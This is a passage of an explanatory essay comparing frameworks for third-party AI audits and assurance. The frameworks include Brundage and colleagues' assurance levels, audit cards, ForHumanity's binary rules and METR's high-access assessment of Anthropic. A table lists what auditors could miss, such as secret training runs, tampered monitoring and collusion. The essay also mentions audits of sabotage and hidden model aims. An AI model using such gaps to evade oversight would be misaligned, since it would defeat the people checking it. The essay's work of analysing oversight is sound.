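Protecting the public may be the hardest of these. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American plans for outside checks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT warns of capture, in which examiners come to serve the companies they examine, and of "regulatory moats", which shield established companies from competitors. CDT also notes that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and could miss harms to civil rights.

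Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". New York's bias audits support this, since an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the same software.

### Audits with a small "a"

ForHumanity, which writes rules for auditing AI, is much stricter about the word "audit". Its *Taxonomy* distinguishes a casual "audit", a close look at an algorithm's fairness, accountability and transparency, from a capitalized "Audit", which follows principles developed in finance. ForHumanity blames the AI ethics industry for mixing up the two and confusing the public.

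An auditor counts as an "Auditor", with a capital letter, only if they are independent and apply rules that a known third party has written and published. The rules must also be "binary", which ForHumanity (2021) defines as allowing a conclusive finding that the thing examined does or doesn't comply. "Dosewell deletes each conversation within 30 days" would make a good binary rule, unlike "Dosewell gives safe advice".

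The binary test is useful because it immediately exposes a missing criterion, but it excludes most of the work that AI researchers call auditing, including the search for a model's hidden aims. The independence test is less strict than it sounds. ForHumanity counts internal auditors as independent because their profession has rules on independence.

### "Assurance" instead of "audit"

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University chose the word "assurance" over "audit" because they associate "audit" with looking for violations after the event. In their scheme, an audit examines a system's results, usually after launch, and tends to be punitive. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it.

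The examiner identifies the people responsible for each stage of a project, interviews them and collects data, code and documents. The examiner then uses a table of good practices to grade process and outcome separately, on a four-grade scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". On one row, Dosewell's maker would get a low process grade if it had never studied how pharmacists currently answer patients, and a low outcome grade if the assistant made the pharmacists' work harder. The examiner combines the grades into one of four verdicts on the whole system. The lowest verdict means the examiner didn't get enough access to judge.

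Kim and colleagues tried this method on two systems. They interviewed four people about a document-labelling tool that a large company had already withdrawn, and seven about a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the labelling tool's designers said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for", a problem an examiner could have discovered before anyone wrote code. Six experts heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly thought it was sound and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to undergo it.

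The trial gives weak support for the method. The researchers didn't collect outcome data from either system, so they tested only the process half of a scheme meant to cover both process and outcomes. The causes of a failure are also easier to find after it has happened. Nobody compared the method with ordinary interviews, which might have revealed the same problems. The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies with comparison groups.

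Their terms will also puzzle accountants, who treat an audit of financial statements as a form of assurance and routinely test a company's processes during one. Kim and colleagues even use "third-party" in an unusual way, to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so employees from another department would qualify.

### Verification, evaluation and frontier AI audits

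The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, uses "assessment" as the umbrella term for work that can involve evaluation, verification or both. If the developer of Dosewell's language model states how much computing power it used in training, checking that figure against the developer's records is verification. Measuring how often the model helps with a cyberattack is evaluation, and so is comparing the developer's security with an industry standard.

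A frontier AI audit is an assessment in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to information that isn't public, so a benchmark that an outsider runs on a public chatbot is an evaluation but not an audit.

Audits can differ greatly in thoroughness, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether that conclusion is favorable to the company or not. At AAL-4, for example, an auditor could conclude with very high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

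| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, "moderate" | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
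| AAL-3, "high" | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model before its own staff can use it. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the testing policy and interview the person in charge. At AAL-2, the auditor would pick several models, inspect the records of each decision and repeat some of the tests. These checks would catch a company that ignored its own policy, but not one that left a model off its list of models. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow all the company's major training runs as they happened and notice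 the missing model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also inspect the chips, in case the company had altered the monitoring to hide a run.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and considered it possible immediately. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and expected that level to become possible by mid-2026.

They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, partly for technical reasons. Auditors at those levels need a reliable account of what all the company's computers have been doing, which is hard to produce. They also need cryptographic records that prove how each model was trained, and a way to examine secret material without being able to leak it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one method for examining such material, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

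The other obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors working over a period of years, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect their work. AAL-4 probably needs government involvement as well, because it could be used to check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and depend on large investments.

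Nobody has tested whether different auditors would assign the same level to the same piece of work. Brundage and colleagues applied the scale to one real case, describing METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. They accept that work at this level would not meet some other fields' standards for an audit.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard list of what to report, which could be a separate document or part of a system card. It has six fields:

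- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how someone chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

In every field, the auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. The researchers drew the list from a survey of 25 papers and refined it after interviewing experts.

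They then scored 20 frontier-model reports published between 2023 and early 2025. Each field got 2 for a thorough account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The scores measured how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work.

The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they examined it. The average for access and resources was only 0.35, because 13 of the 20 reports gave no information about them and none gave a thorough account. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports mentioned this, all written by developers. The seven reports from outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero, although payment matters most to readers when outsiders do the work.

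The sample is small and the scores involve judgement, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. All 20 reports are now old, so the figures don't show how much testers disclose today.

A risk taxonomy lists the dangers an examiner should look for, which an audit card doesn't. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing company Eticas, sorts risks, not kinds of check, into 10 categories and 70 subcategories. It also shows how to grade a model on one risk. In published tests, an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its conversation 0%, 51% or 84% of the time, depending on how hard the testers pushed. Eticas bases the grade on the worst result, so the model got an E.

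### One assessment under every scheme

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test of these schemes because METR avoids the word "audit" and calls the work a "high-access assessment". Seven schemes can be applied to it, including an additional one from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes people who generate facts from people who analyse evidence. A tester who gets Dosewell to recommend a fatal dose generates a fact, while someone who reads that result alongside forty others to decide whether a hospital should use the product analyses evidence. Buck also asks whether a report's conclusions depend on facts it doesn't state, and whether its format makes companies easy to compare.

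| Scheme | Where METR's assessment fits | Is it an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT's spectrum | Informs; focused; medium independence | The scheme doesn't decide |
| ForHumanity | No binary rule to comply with | Only in the casual sense, if at all |
| Kim and colleagues | Examines a process while it is happening, in order to understand it | No, it is closer to "assurance" |
| Brundage and colleagues | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Arguably, if the companion review counts as part of it |
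| Audit cards | Most fields can be filled in | Doubtful, because the subject is a company's research and not a model |
| Buck | Generates facts and analyses evidence, much of it unpublished | The scheme doesn't decide |
| Eticas | No place, because the scheme sorts risks | The scheme doesn't decide |

The work falls short of high independence on CDT's scale because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it, but couldn't publish the redacted evidence.

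The assurance level is harder to settle. METR's eleven weeks of interviews and work with internal data suggest AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor should be able to examine the key systems closely, and Lorica notes that METR's access to them was restricted. Since each level includes the requirements of the one below, AAL-1 is the safer label. A reader who saw only "AAL-1", though, would unfairly assume that METR had taken most of Anthropic's statements on trust.

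Whether METR's work counts as an audit depends partly on whether its companion review is included. In the main report, METR measured the speed of research without applying a standard. In the companion review, it checked Anthropic's claims about risk and compared the company's models with an early warning threshold. Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit requires both verification and evaluation against standards, so the two reports together come much closer to meeting it than the main report alone.

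Buck would prefer different organisations to do these two kinds of work, because they take different skills, and finds it "pretty weird" that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often group them together. METR's project is a reasonable counterexample, because METR's own calculations from Anthropic's data helped it see that the company's public account was misleadingly reassuring. But one project isn't enough to show that combining the two usually works better.

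The schemes give the same work by METR different names because they use different criteria. ForHumanity looks for a rule, Kim and colleagues look at timing and purpose, Brundage and colleagues look at access and at what the auditor checks, and Staufer and colleagues look for a model. A reader deciding how far to trust the finding would learn most from the audit card, which gives no verdict but would list the redactions, the interviews, the free use of Anthropic's models and the absence of payment. Even a complete card would show only that METR had described its limits well, and the redacted evidence would still be missing.

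### More labels, more confusion?

The proposals provide some evidence for the objection that they add meanings to a field that already has too many. Kim and colleagues use "assurance" differently from accountants. Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for formal evaluations of models, the kind of use ForHumanity complains about. After writing most of their paper, Brundage and colleagues discovered that someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, and that AAL also stands for "Authenticator Assurance Level", a term from computer security. Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when a conclusion rests on unstated facts, but finds the phrase too negative and expects to replace it.

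Defenders of scales can reply that an unfamiliar label like "AAL-1" gives readers a reason to look it up, whereas readers who see "assurance" may think they already know what it means. Brundage and colleagues also list what the auditor could miss at each level, and few system cards include such a list. These arguments support using levels but do little to justify giving old words new meanings.

Researchers could test the reply fairly easily by giving two groups of hospital managers the same findings and asking what the auditor might have missed. One group would also see an assurance level and its definition, and the other a plain paragraph about the auditor's access and time. If the managers who saw the level did no better than the others, the level would not be worth learning.

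### Is honesty enough?

*When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by someone who built and marketed automated red-teaming tools, argues that the field needs "just a bit of honesty about what we do" rather than better terminology. The author objects to people who run a set of ready-made prompts, produce a nice report and call it red teaming, but not to AI developers who borrow a security term. Buyers should ask what the term means in each case.

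This is sensible advice for a buyer who can ask questions, as a hospital can of Dosewell's maker, but most people who read a system card cannot question the laboratory it mentions. Honest people also leave things out. Nothing in Staufer and colleagues' results suggests that the people who wrote the seven outside reports concealed how they were chosen or paid, and perhaps nobody thought to include it. A form with a box for payment would have reminded them, and readers would have noticed if it was left empty.

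A dishonest supplier can still fill in the form with vague phrases such as "appropriate access" and "qualified experts". The form helps most when someone checks the answers or when a buyer can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question. But the essay and audit cards barely conflict, because a card is a plain description with a checklist to make sure it is complete.

### Who gains from the definitions

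Many of the people who propose these schemes could profit from them. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped fund Kim and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which test or certify AI systems. ForHumanity states in *Independent Audit of AI Systems* that it builds audit rules, so it has a reason to define a proper audit as one that applies such rules. Desai's criticism of the White House accord may also reflect self-interest.

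The usual reply is that the people who do this work know the most about it, and that excluding them would leave the definitions to people who had never tried to get information out of an AI company. Some of the proposals would also restrict the people who wrote them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their finances, wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They also rated METR's review at the lowest of their four levels, although three of the co-authors work at METR.

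These are good signs, but a scheme can restrict its authors and still bring them customers. If governments required an AAL-2 audit of every leading developer, somebody would earn at least a million dollars from each one. A better protection is to publish enough detail for a competitor to apply the scheme without the author's help. The audit-card checklist is detailed enough for that, and Kim and colleagues have put their interview questions and grading table online. Eticas has published its categories and one complete example, but not the thresholds for its other grades, so a company that got an E for a different risk might be unable to check whether another auditor would have given it a C.
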